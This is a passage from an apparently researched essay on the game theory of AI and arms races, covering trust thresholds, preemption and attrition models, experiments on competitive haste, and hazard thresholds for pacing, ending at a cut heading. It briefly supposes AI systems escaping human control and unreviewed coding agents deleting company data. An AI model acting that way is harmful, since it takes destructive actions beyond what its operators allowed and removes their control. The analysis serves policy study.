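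Schelling (1980) gives the full analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Each side gets 1 from peace and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets h and its victim gets −h. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, a hidden preference for war or a mistake. Peace survives as long as that probability is below 1 − h for both sides. This is the trust threshold in another form, since each side must be restrained with a probability above h.

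Suppose h is 0.5 and each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally. These risks don't compound, because both sides know that 20% is below the limit that would justify attacking first, so neither has to fear a pre-emptive attack. If one side's chance of attacking irrationally rises above the limit, to 80% for example, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks as well, which makes war certain.

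The risks do compound if fear makes people nervous and nervousness makes them more likely to shoot, or if each side acts on a warning system that can be wrong. Schelling also concluded that a side may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's alarm system. Suppose winning a surprise attack is worth 1.2, more than peace, so that attacking is the dominant strategy. If only half of all attempts achieve surprise, an attempt is worth 0.6 on average, and peace remains stable as long as the risk of irrational attack is below 40%.

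### How rare committed racers undo restraint

Baliga and Sjöström produce the spiral without nervousness or faulty alarms. In their model, two governments choose whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, which may be financial, political or moral, but doesn't know the other's. A government that builds alone gains μ minus its cost, and one that doesn't build while its rival does loses d. If neither builds, both get zero. A government whose cost is below μ is a committed racer, which builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other government would prefer that neither build, but would build if it were sure its rival would.

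Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, d is 20 and μ is 0.1. Only 1% of possible governments are then committed racers. But a 1% chance of losing 20 leads governments with costs slightly above 0.1 to build too, which raises the share that builds to 3%. A 3% chance of facing an armed rival persuades others, and the share rises to 7%, then 15%, 31% and 62%, until every possible government builds. An arms race is therefore certain, even though the chance that both governments are committed racers is only 1 in 10,000.

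Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is at most c. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, which they call the multiplier condition, the race is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. The condition fails if governments that are almost willing to race are rare enough. For example, if the probability of a cost below c is (c/10)² instead of c/10, the process stops almost immediately, with about one government in 10,000 building.

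The two analyses are compatible. In Schelling's version everyone knows how close each side is to attacking, so neither side has to worry that the other is secretly wavering and might attack out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström likewise find that no contagion can occur if one government's preferences are public. With the uniform costs above, a government known to have a cost of at least 0.3 can stay unarmed alongside any rival that isn't a committed racer. A state that wants restraint may therefore benefit from making its own reluctance to race easy to verify, even if its rival reveals nothing.

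### When talk is enough

Every government wants its rival to hold back, whether or not it plans to race itself, and can easily promise restraint, so a peaceful message seems worthless as evidence of its intentions. Baliga and Sjöström show that such a message can still work if committed racers are rare, because of differences in who is willing to sound aggressive.

Suppose each government announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing whether to build. Governments that strongly dislike building say Dove sincerely. Those most eager to build, including all the committed racers, also say Dove, because that gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Governments in between say Hawk because they care most about matching the other side's choice, and saying Hawk removes doubt about what that choice will be. Two Hawks both refrain, while a Hawk and a Dove both build. After two Dove messages,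 each side knows that its rival is either sincere or very eager. With the in-between governments ruled out, fear of the eager ones can no longer spread through them to the sincere ones, so the sincere governments refrain.

As committed racers become rarer, the probability of an arms race in this equilibrium falls towards zero. But sincere governments occasionally trust a committed racer. Baliga and Sjöström interpret the naval agreement of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, as an example, because Hitler never intended to keep it. The same game also has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore all messages, and another in which talk avoids a race only about half the time.

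### A side that expects to win decisively

The argument requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back, and some writers on AI doubt that they do. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation yields the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

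A side is tempted to rush alone when it expects speed to bring a decisive victory at little danger. Being likely to win isn't enough, and the frontrunner in the moratorium model is actually the easier of the two states to persuade, because it can expect to win without taking the risk. But suppose one side in the illustrative game, with an advantage of 0.15, believes the risks are a third of what its rival thinks they are. It then expects to gain 0.15 from rushing alone and to risk only 0.1. It rushes, and so does its rival, which would have preferred restraint. One such side is enough to destroy the assurance game, and talk can't help, because that side isn't rushing out of distrust.

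The argument therefore depends heavily on the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume. They derive it from surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates differ widely. A government that puts the risk at 5% would join a mutual pause between evenly matched states only if C reached 2.9, rather than 1.6. Even that threshold is probably too low, because the formula shrinks the boost from racing along with the risk. If the boost stays the same, the threshold is 6.8. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit in Britain. These show concern, but they don't show that any government considers losing control several times as bad as winning is good. The US Department of War's stated view that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment suggests that at least one important institution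 doesn't consider it that bad.

The laggard may object for a different reason. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on *pacing* (holding AI development to the speed of safety work) if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. Salib concludes that the United States must be ready to back its offer with a threat to throttle China's progress. Reassurance alone would then not be enough, because the deal would depend on changing China's payoffs.

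The assurance view is harder to apply to the speed of acting. If an unreviewed action harms only the side that took it, and each side's risk is independent of the other's speed, the greed and fear tests become identical, so neither side's choice depends on whether it trusts the other. Where acting first could disarm the rival, Baliga and Sjöström expect a prisoner's dilemma, to which their results on talk do not apply.

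## The view that speed races are contests of timing

Companies and states usually decide how long to test a system before releasing it, or how many more months to let agents run without review, rather than choosing once between fast and slow. They can also watch their rivals in the meantime. Tan (2026) makes this objection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* to the RAND model, in which Abraham and colleagues describe two countries deciding whether to start racing. Tan assumes the race is already under way and asks when each side will deploy what it has built.

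In a *preemption game*, waiting makes the prize bigger or surer, but whoever acts first gets most of it, which leads people to act too early. Phillips (2014), in *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, mentions a simple example called "grab-the-dollar", in which a pot of money grows by one unit each period and either of two players can take it at any time. Both want a bigger pot, but each worries that the other will grab it first. In a *war of attrition*, continuing hurts both sides, but each holds on in the hope that the other will quit, which leads people to stop too late.

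### Acting before the evidence is in

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models the tradeoff between acting first and gathering more evidence before acting. Two players consider the same risky, irreversible step, such as starting mass production of a self-driving car. The step is profitable only if the project is good, and neither player knows whether it is. At any moment, a player can take the step, abandon the project for a payoff of zero, or keep gathering evidence. Neither player sees what the other has found or done.

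The evidence is either a *breakthrough*, which proves that the project is good, or a *breakdown*, which proves that it is bad. In the model, a bad project produces a breakdown sooner, on average, than a good one produces a breakthrough. A player who has found nothing therefore becomes more optimistic over time.

Players gather evidence because finding a breakdown lets them avoid a step they would regret. Bai calls this the learning motive, and it is strongest when a player is unsure. The preemption motive pushes players to act sooner, because the rival may act while they are still checking. A player working alone would check until their confidence reached a fixed level and then act. With a rival this can't be an equilibrium, since the rival would act just before that point. Bai's players instead check for a while and then act at a random moment. They also face a winner's curse. A player is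 more likely to be first if the project is bad, because the rival may have found a breakdown and quietly dropped out.

The payoffs in one of Bai's examples show how strong the preemption motive can be. In a good project, the first to act gets 1 and the second gets 0.3, or each gets 0.5 if they act together. In a bad project these payoffs are −1, −1.7 and −1.5. Now suppose that evidence is free and the players can wait as long as they like. With these numbers, a player does best either to act at once or to check until certain. If both check, each has an even chance of finding the breakthrough first, so a good project is worth 0.65 to each on average and a bad one costs nothing. The payoffs then depend on how likely the project is to be good:

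| Chance the project is good | Both check (R) | Act at once, rival checks (T) | Check, rival acts at once (S) | Both act at once (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.30 | checking dominant |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 | chicken |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.30 | prisoner's dilemma |

At 90%, each player does better to act without any evidence, whatever the other does, even though the evidence is free and both would get nearly twice as much if they collected it. Collecting it still takes time, which may lose a player first place. Bai describes this as a second cost of information, which depends on the rival's behaviour and remains even when the direct cost is zero.

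Bai claims more than the table supports. Bai's formula implies that both players acting at once is an equilibrium as soon as acting together breaks even, which here happens at a 75% chance that the project is good. But the formula compares acting at once with a very short delay. A player who has already lost first place loses nothing more by waiting, and can check for as long as necessary. If evidence is free, checking therefore remains the better reply to a rival who acts at once until the chance reaches 88%.

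Bai also describes an equilibrium in which moderately confident players choose at random between acting and abandoning the project, again without looking at free evidence. This seems wrong if second place in a good project has value, because these players expect a payoff of zero, while a player who checked the free evidence and acted only on a breakthrough would expect more. So the result about ignoring free evidence seems to hold only for very confident players.

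Bai finds that as the number of players grows, the range of beliefs in which they gather evidence shrinks towards nothing, unless the advantage of being first shrinks too. Making second place worse can instead lead to caution, though only because each player comes to expect that it has already lost. Suppose the first to act on a good project gets 1, the second loses 0.2, and breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.6 a month. A player who has found nothing after three months should then give up, because if the project were good, the rival would probably have found out and acted by now.

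### How people behave when a rival may act first

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) put 260 students at Arizona State University in a similar position. The students guessed which of two colours covered most of a grid of 25 tiles, and they could uncover tiles one by one before guessing. A correct guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, but students in the competitive groups got nothing for a guess if their rival had already guessed correctly. A journal approved the design and analysis plan before the experiment began.

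Competing students uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were about 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. Some groups had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could also have beaten their rivals by working faster. Competition lowered their accuracy by about 7 points too, but there was no sign that it made them solve the problems any faster.

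Participants in this study competed against the recorded results of earlier students who had worked alone, so one person's haste could not make the other hastier. It might not have done so even with live rivals. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that the best reply to a rival who guesses after very few tiles is to uncover many, because such a rival is often wrong and a wrong guess leaves the point available. Competitors may therefore respond to a hasty rival by slowing down if a failed first attempt leaves the prize open.

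*Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) studies a game without this protection. Two players draw free sample payoffs from two urns at the same pace. As soon as one player stops, that player picks an urn and the opponent must take the other. Of the 180 University of Basel students in the experiment, 36 played alone and 144 competed. Phillips, whose doctoral thesis includes the study, reports that the median number of draws fell from 18 among those playing alone to 1 among those competing.

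Simulations of the game show why so little checking can make sense. If the rival will stop after eight draws, a player who stops after seven has an 83% chance of getting the better urn, and one who stops after five still has an 80% chance. A player who plans nine draws has a 16% chance, because the rival chooses first. Since stopping a few draws early lowers a player's chance far less than stopping just after the rival, a player who is unsure of the rival's pace has reason to hurry. If the rival is equally likely to stop anywhere between 1 and 50 draws, the best plan is to stop after six. AI developers seldom know how long their rivals will test a system, so the same asymmetry probably affects them.

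The harm from drawing fewer samples depends on what the extra draws would have revealed. In *Decisions from experience*, Frey (2020) had 277 online participants play a similar game in one of three settings. In the "kind" setting, a few draws are enough to identify the better option. In the two "wicked" settings, one moderate and one extreme, one option has rare but extreme outcomes, so a small sample usually points to the wrong option. The extreme setting requires more draws than the moderate one. Participants took about 14 draws alone and 4 when competing, and took no more in the wicked settings than in the kind one.

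| Setting | Better option chosen, alone | Better option chosen, competing | Gap in value between the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 90% | 83% | 2 |
| Moderately wicked | 89% | 74% | 40 |
| Extremely wicked | 74% | 62% | 40 |

The competitive figures cover only the players who chose first. Multiplying the drop in their good choices by the value of a good choice gives a loss from haste of about 0.1 points per decision in the kind setting, 6 in the moderately wicked one and 5 in the extreme one. The loss was smaller in the extreme setting than in the moderate one because people working alone often missed the rare outcomes too. AI accidents are likely to be more like the wicked settings, since a decision delay exists mainly to catch rare and serious errors.

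These urn games don't show that rivalry makes the group worse off, because one player always ends up with the better urn. They also involve small sums and single decisions, unlike experiments in which people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development.

### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the comparison

In Bai's model, a mistake harms the player who makes it. Tan considers a race to AGI in which a mistake ruins both sides, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect when the two sides deploy.

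Suppose it costs I to deploy AGI. With probability r the system escapes control, which costs each side D. Otherwise the first side to deploy gets V and the other gets nothing. The two positions are then worth

leading: (1 − r)V − rD − I

following: −rD.

The term rD appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is therefore better than following if (1 − r)V > I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

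As an invented example, suppose r is 20%, D is 200 and I is 8. Leading is then better than following if V exceeds 10. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds 60, because V must also make up for an expected loss of 40 from the catastrophe. Tan calls the range between 10 and 60 the "suicide region", where a side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. At a V of 30, for example, leading is worth −24 and following is worth −40. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 110 but the lower limit stays at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying anyone.

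This depends on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. Suppose instead that holding back changes the risk from r to r′. Following is then worth −r′D, and leading is better only if

(1 − r)V − I > (r − r′)D.

As in the fear test, racing is better than holding back only if the gain from being first exceeds the added risk multiplied by the harm. Tan's result is the case in which the added risk is zero, which the RAND model also assumes. With V at 30, the gain is 16. If the harm is 200, holding back would be better if a rival that no longer felt hurried tested for longer and cut the risk from 20% to below 12%. A larger catastrophe would take a smaller cut to overturn the conclusion, and with a harm of 2,000, a risk just below 19.2% would be enough. In Tan's model, the risk falls the longer a developer works on safety, so it is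 hard to see why a rival with more time would be no safer.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence confirms how much depends on this assumption. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds back can expect peace to continue, so the cost of war counts in full against striking first. In a race to AGI, the cost of disaster, D, can also push a side to deploy sooner. If D is 200 and a government puts its own risk of disaster at 20% and its rival's at 30%, it will expect deploying first to save 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and finds the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A frightening accident would strengthen this incentive for a side that still thought itself safer than its rival, because it would raise that side's estimate of D.

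The comparison between leading and following also leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys yet. That is worth zero to each, which is much better than −24. A side that is confident its rival will wait should therefore wait too, so within the suicide region the two sides are in something like an assurance game. But V may grow. If both expect it to pass 60, each will want to deploy just before the other does, then just before that, and the reasoning runs back to 10 as it does from a known last round. Tan similarly expects that if each side can verify the other's progress, they could relax while AGI was far away but would sprint once it was close.

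Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would help and proposes two ways to change the payoffs instead. The first is to guarantee the follower a share of V. A quarter share moves the point at which leading beats following from 10 to 20, and with an equal split nobody gains by being first. The second is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the developer take full account of the harm to both sides, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that.

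### Waiting for the other side to stop

Rivals may also keep racing long after both regret it. Suppose two software companies have dropped human review of their agents' actions, and each now loses *c* a month to accidents and repairs. Both would like to restore review, but the first to do so loses its most impatient customers, worth *v*, to the other, which can then restore review whenever it likes. The company that gives in first gets a payoff of zero, before subtracting what it has already spent.

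To find the equilibrium in which both companies behave alike, consider one of them deciding whether to hold out a little longer, for a time dt. Holding out costs c·dt. If the rival gives in at a rate of h per month, holding out wins v with probability h·dt. The company is indifferent if the cost equals the expected gain:

c = hv, so h = c/v.

If the rival gave in at a rate higher than c/v, the company would certainly hold out, and if the rate were lower, it would give in at once. Neither can happen if both follow the same plan. They also cannot both plan to give in on a fixed date, because each would gain by holding out slightly longer. So each company gives in at random, at the rate c/v.

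Let v be 0.5 and c be 0.05 a month. Each company then gives in at a rate of 10% a month. The contest ends when either company gives in, so it ends at a rate of 20% a month and lasts five months on average. About one contest in eleven lasts more than a year. On average, each company loses 0.25 during the contest, which equals the value of its even chance of winning 0.5. Each company's expected gain is therefore zero, and together they lose as much as the prize is worth, just as trading firms spend the value of stale quotes on speed. If they could restore review at the same moment and share the customers equally, each would be 0.25 better off.

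Making the race more painful doesn't reduce these losses. If c doubles, the contest lasts half as long, but each company still loses 0.25 on average. Halving v, however, halves both the length and the loss. Long-term contracts, for example, might lower v by making it harder for customers to leave a company that slows down.

The game also has equilibria in which one company never gives in and the other gives in immediately. Neither wastes anything, but both have a reason to appear reckless, because a company that convinces its rival it will never stop wins the prize outright. Players have the same incentive in chicken, and a war of attrition is essentially chicken played over time.

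A speed race is a contest of timing only if both sides want to stop and each gains by stopping second. High-frequency trading fails the first condition, because a firm that wins most of its races doesn't want to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather keep racing than be the only slow one, so neither stops. The second condition requires a lasting gain from stopping last, so it fails if customers return as soon as both companies have restored review. It is easier to meet in a race to build AI, because a developer that pauses a month after its rival may keep a month's lead. Each side must also see quickly that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh have studied how the speed of monitoring affects an AI race in which stopping is irreversible.

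The risk of a shared disaster counts toward c only to the extent that giving in reduces it. In the example, a 0.5% monthly risk of losing 10 would account for the whole 0.05, provided that the risk ends when one company slows down. If one fast company is as dangerous as two, the company that gives in first still faces the same risk until its rival also slows down, so it has less reason to give in.

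## The view that slowing down alone can pay

A side that slows down usually relies on its rival's promise, its rival's fear of retaliation or a reasonable chance that the rival will slow down too. The case for slowing down alone does not depend on a promise. It applies in four situations, which the payoffs of the illustrative game help to define.

| Situation | Slowing down alone pays if |
|---|---|
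| Haste costs its user more than it gains | R > T and S > P |
| The rival's haste makes caution the best reply | T > R and S > P, and the rival will be fast |
| The leader has time to spare | the pause makes it safer and ends before the rival catches up |
| The rival responds to visible slowness | xR + (1 − x)S > yT + (1 − y)P |

In the last row, x is the chance that the rival goes slowly after seeing restraint, and y is the chance that it does so after seeing haste.

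### When caution is the best reply

Suppose a company earns an extra 2 a month by letting its coding agents act without review, but in 3% of months an agent deletes something that costs the company 100 to replace. Skipping review then earns the company 2 a month but loses it an average of 3. The company should restore review even if its rival never does, so slowing down is its dominant strategy.

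If the disaster harms both sides, going slowly is the dominant strategy only when haste is dangerous enough that neither the greed test nor the fear test is met. In Fudenberg and Koh's development model, a high enough hazard also rules out perpetual racing.

In a game of chicken, a side facing a fast rival is better off slowing down, even if it cares only about its own payoff. But it still does worse than its rival, getting 0.2 to the rival's 0.6 in the earlier example, and showing early on that it will give way encourages the rival to speed up.

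### A leader with time to spare

A leader can pause without losing its place if it resumes before its rival catches up. The leader may have more time than its lead suggests, because a follower that progresses partly by copying has less to copy as the gap closes. In one variant of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind takes 9.1 months to catch up.

A leader may even gain from a pause that puts its lead at risk. In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, with the settings used earlier, one possible frontrunner wins 95% of the time if both states race or both pause. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls to 82%, but it is certain to keep control of what it builds. If both race, it keeps control in only 85% of its wins, so its chance of both winning and keeping control is 81%. Even a government that considers losing control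 no worse than losing the race would therefore do slightly better to pause alone.

Pausing alone is much harder to justify when the lead is smaller. A frontrunner with a 73% chance of winning if both sides move at the same pace should pause alone only if losing control is at least 4.3 times as bad as winning is good. For a state level with its rival, the threshold is 8.9 times.

### Slowing down where the rival can see it

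In the assurance game with a speed advantage of 0.15, two fast sides get 0.1 each. If one of them slows down visibly and can't easily reverse the decision before the other responds, the rival would get 0.5 for slowing down too and 0.35 for staying fast. It therefore slows down, and both end up with 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same move would fail because the rival would stay fast, leaving the first side with −0.2.

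People seem to respond to each other's restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice rose by 80 to 90% if their opponent had just made one. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses.

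AI companies may respond less to a rival's slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories. In this model, when one laboratory adopts the pace that would suit all three, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. With a different prize, they may not slow down at all.

### Two arguments that racing defeats itself

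Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute three of the four payoffs in the usual case for racing to AGI. They lower P, the payoff from a mutual race, because of possible catastrophes that include AI escaping human control, deliberate misuse by whoever commands it, and a war that one state starts to stop another's project. Solving the technical problem of control would prevent only the first. A race also leaves less time to solve that problem. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

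Proponents of this view assign a lower value to T, the payoff from racing alone, because a state might have to be many steps ahead of its rival to dominate it, and such a lead is hard to keep. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

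Finally, they raise R, the payoff from mutual restraint, from 3 to 5, because cooperation and perhaps deterrence would reduce the risks. This turns the game into an assurance game. But it does little for a side that slows down alone, because the extra value comes from agreements, inspections and penalties that that side lacks. Without that extra value, restraint is better than racing only if it changes what the rival does.

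They also leave S, the payoff to a lone cautious side, at 0, which is always below P. With these payoffs, racing is therefore still the best reply to a rival that will race regardless, although they take no stand on that case. They allow in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If P fell below S for that reason, caution would become the best reply to a racing rival.

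Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that one side's restraint makes the other's more likely. The condition for visible slowness gives a rough idea of how strong that influence must be for restraint to pay. Suppose the rival would certainly race if it saw haste. In their original prisoner's dilemma, where R is 3 and P is 2, restraint pays if it makes the rival more than two-thirds likely to hold back. When they lower P to 1, the threshold falls to one-third. They intend only the order of their payoffs to matter, so these fractions are just illustrations. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival also has no reason to hold back unless it expects to meet the same opponent again.

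In 2025 they cited modest government investment in the most advanced AI, the movement of researchers between leading laboratories and countries, and the many advanced models that anyone could download as evidence that the United States and China were not yet racing. But Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development and the leaders of other American AI firms supported him, which suggests that the companies, at least, thought they were in a race.

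Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also dispute the value of winning, but they start from their opponents' own assumptions. The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, the winner faces three dangers:

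- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished. If it can steal the technology instead, it may keep pace, and the leader gains little.
- **Loss of control.** To overpower every other military, AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave its developers very little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, and could use it to stage a coup. A state that raced to protect democracy might lose it this way.

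If a state had an independent 80% chance of escaping each of the three dangers, it would get what it raced for only about half the time.

Their reasoning is stronger than their evidence. They cite Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and a war game about AI in which states regularly turned to military force after falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. None of this shows how probable the three dangers are.

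Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers subjugation as bad as extinction, it will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. Holding back becomes better if American restraint cuts the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%, or if losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as subjugation, assuming that China would be just as likely to lose control of its system.

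They conclude that the race is an assurance game, in which each state should still race if it expects the other to. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change this when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification instead. Neither paper therefore shows that restraint is the best reply to a rival determined to race. Both papers give a reason to think the rival has less to gain from exploiting restraint than it expects, but visible restraint can work only if the rival believes this.

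### Why a slower shop can earn more

A slower side can sometimes profit even if its rival stays fast. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study one kind of speed, how often companies change their prices. They recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers for about a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

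Their model explains how the slow retailers can afford this. Suppose two shops have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. If instead one shop sets its price for the whole week and the other can revise its price halfway through, the fast shop's best reply to a price of p is (1 + p)/2, so when the slow shop charges 10 cents more, the fast shop will charge 5 cents more. The slow shop therefore loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would if its rival's price stayed the same. It charges 1.20 and sells 0.9 units, while the fast shop charges 1.10 and sells 1.1.

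| Profit of one shop | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1.08 |
| Fast | 1.21 | 1 |

As in the game of chicken, each shop wants to be fast if the other is slow, and slow if the other is fast. But the slow shop earns more when its rival is fast than when both are slow, whereas the side that gives way in chicken would prefer mutual restraint. If both shops were fast, either would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become the slow one.

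The two shops sell two units between them in every case, so their extra profit of 0.29 comes entirely from customers paying higher prices. In a version fitted to the five retailers, Brown and MacKay estimate that the differences in speed raise prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lower consumer surplus by 4%. Consumer surplus is the difference between what the goods are worth to customers and what they pay.

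A legal settlement in Australia produced a similar result. The competition regulator took five petrol chains to court for sharing their prices through a private platform every 15 or 30 minutes. One chain, identified as Coles in the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), agreed to leave the platform. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found that this chain then changed its prices less often and charged more. Drivers paid margins that were 5.9 cents a litre higher at that chain and 3.4 cents higher at its rivals, increases of roughly 50%. The slower chain lost a third of its market share, but its profit rose by 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77%.

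The fast side can also use its speed as a threat. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a company whose software undercuts a slower rival almost at once unless the rival keeps its price high. If the company can commit to this rule for long enough, it can earn more than its share of a cartel's profits and can leave customers worse off than a cartel would.

In the pricing model, a slow shop can prosper only because its fast rival raises its own price when the slow shop sets a high one. In high-frequency trading, a fast firm instead trades against a slow firm's outdated quotes before they can be changed, so the slow firm earns nothing. Unilateral slowness can be an equilibrium in the pricing model, but it makes nobody safer there, because the model contains no disaster for caution to prevent.

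### What a lone pause gives away

The standard objection to unilateral restraint is that it only gives a rival the lead. Gan reports this objection from inside the AI industry, where a laboratory that slows its research may lose commercial leadership. The objection holds in the RAND model, in which a country that holds back alone loses ground and is no safer. In other cases, whether it holds depends on how fast the rival catches up, whether the side that slowed can recover from second place, and whether the rival's haste still endangers the side that slowed.

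Fast catch-up both weakens and strengthens the case for pausing alone. If a rival can copy or steal a new model within weeks, a leader can safely pause for only weeks. But racing would also have gained it only a few weeks' lead, and if it fell behind, it could catch up just as quickly. A lone pause is most dangerous if the rival can catch up on its own and then take a permanent lead.

How much a company or state loses by coming second depends heavily on how long it stays behind. Suppose a month of caution costs a company 1 in lost sales. If the customers come back the next month, it loses only that 1. If they never come back, it loses 1 every month, which has a present value of 100 at a monthly discount factor of 0.99. For a state that expects the winner to gain permanent military dominance, the loss could be greater still. However, Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improved military power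 only gradually, other states could keep up and coming second would not be decisive.

The third question is how much a side reduces its own risk by slowing down alone. In the chicken example, slowing down alone cuts the risk of disaster from 5% to 1%, but in the prisoner's dilemma it cuts the risk only from 4% to 3%. Where accidents harm only the side that causes them, the side that slows down avoids the whole risk.

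A company acting alone can usually justify delaying an agent's decisions for review more easily than pausing development. When an agent deletes the wrong database, most of the harm falls on the company that ran it, and if the company finds review too burdensome, it can stop reviewing the next day. A laboratory that pauses development is still exposed to whatever its rival builds, and it can't recover the months its rival has gained.

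## How dangerous haste must be before restraint holds

Greater danger doesn't always deter haste. In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe doesn't change when players deploy, because they choose only between deploying first and deploying second, and leader and follower suffer the catastrophe alike. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that the level of danger determines whether two firms can hold back. Their firms can both stay slow for as long as they like, so each compares a safe future with a dangerous one.

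### Putting a single number on the danger

Let g be the fixed speed at which safety research advances, as a share of the firms' maximum speed. Pacing here means developing at speed g, so two pacing firms that start level with safety research stay level with it and run no risk. If either firm goes faster, both face a hazard that may grow with that firm's lead over safety research.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, with α larger than β. Each firm's profit grows at α − β if both race at full speed, but at only g(α − β) if both pace. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and costs them nothing else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier, so their thresholds apply to firms that care only about profit.

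The hazard can change during a race, so firms need a way to compare the whole race with the alternative. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as the changing one does. It is an average of the hazards during the race, with the most weight on the dates that contribute most to expected profit. Distant dates count for less because firms discount them and may not survive to see them.

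Let R be the value of racing forever from a point level with safety, divided by current profit, and let r be the rate at which firms discount the future. Then

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

If the hazard is a constant λ, discounting and the risk of disaster together reduce the value of future profit at rate r + λ, while growth raises it at rate α − β. So R is 1/(r + λ − α + β), and substituting this into the formula gives λ.

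### Three regions

Profits grow faster under joint racing than under joint pacing, by (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is below that figure, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, even after allowing for disaster. Permanent pacing then fails, because either firm can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does. Threats can't lower this threshold, since the worst a rival can do is race.

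The second threshold comes from the position of a firm that is level with safety and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm slows to the pace of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress sets it back by β either way, so β does not affect the comparison.

| Effective hazard | Permanent pacing | Always racing |
|---|---|---|
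| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | fails | equilibrium |
| Between the two values | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half speed. The thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. These firms can sustain pacing only if racing carries an effective hazard of at least 5% a year, or a 39% chance of disaster within a decade. Between the thresholds, they face something like an assurance game, as the two states do in the middle range of the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues.

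### A leader deciding whether to slow down

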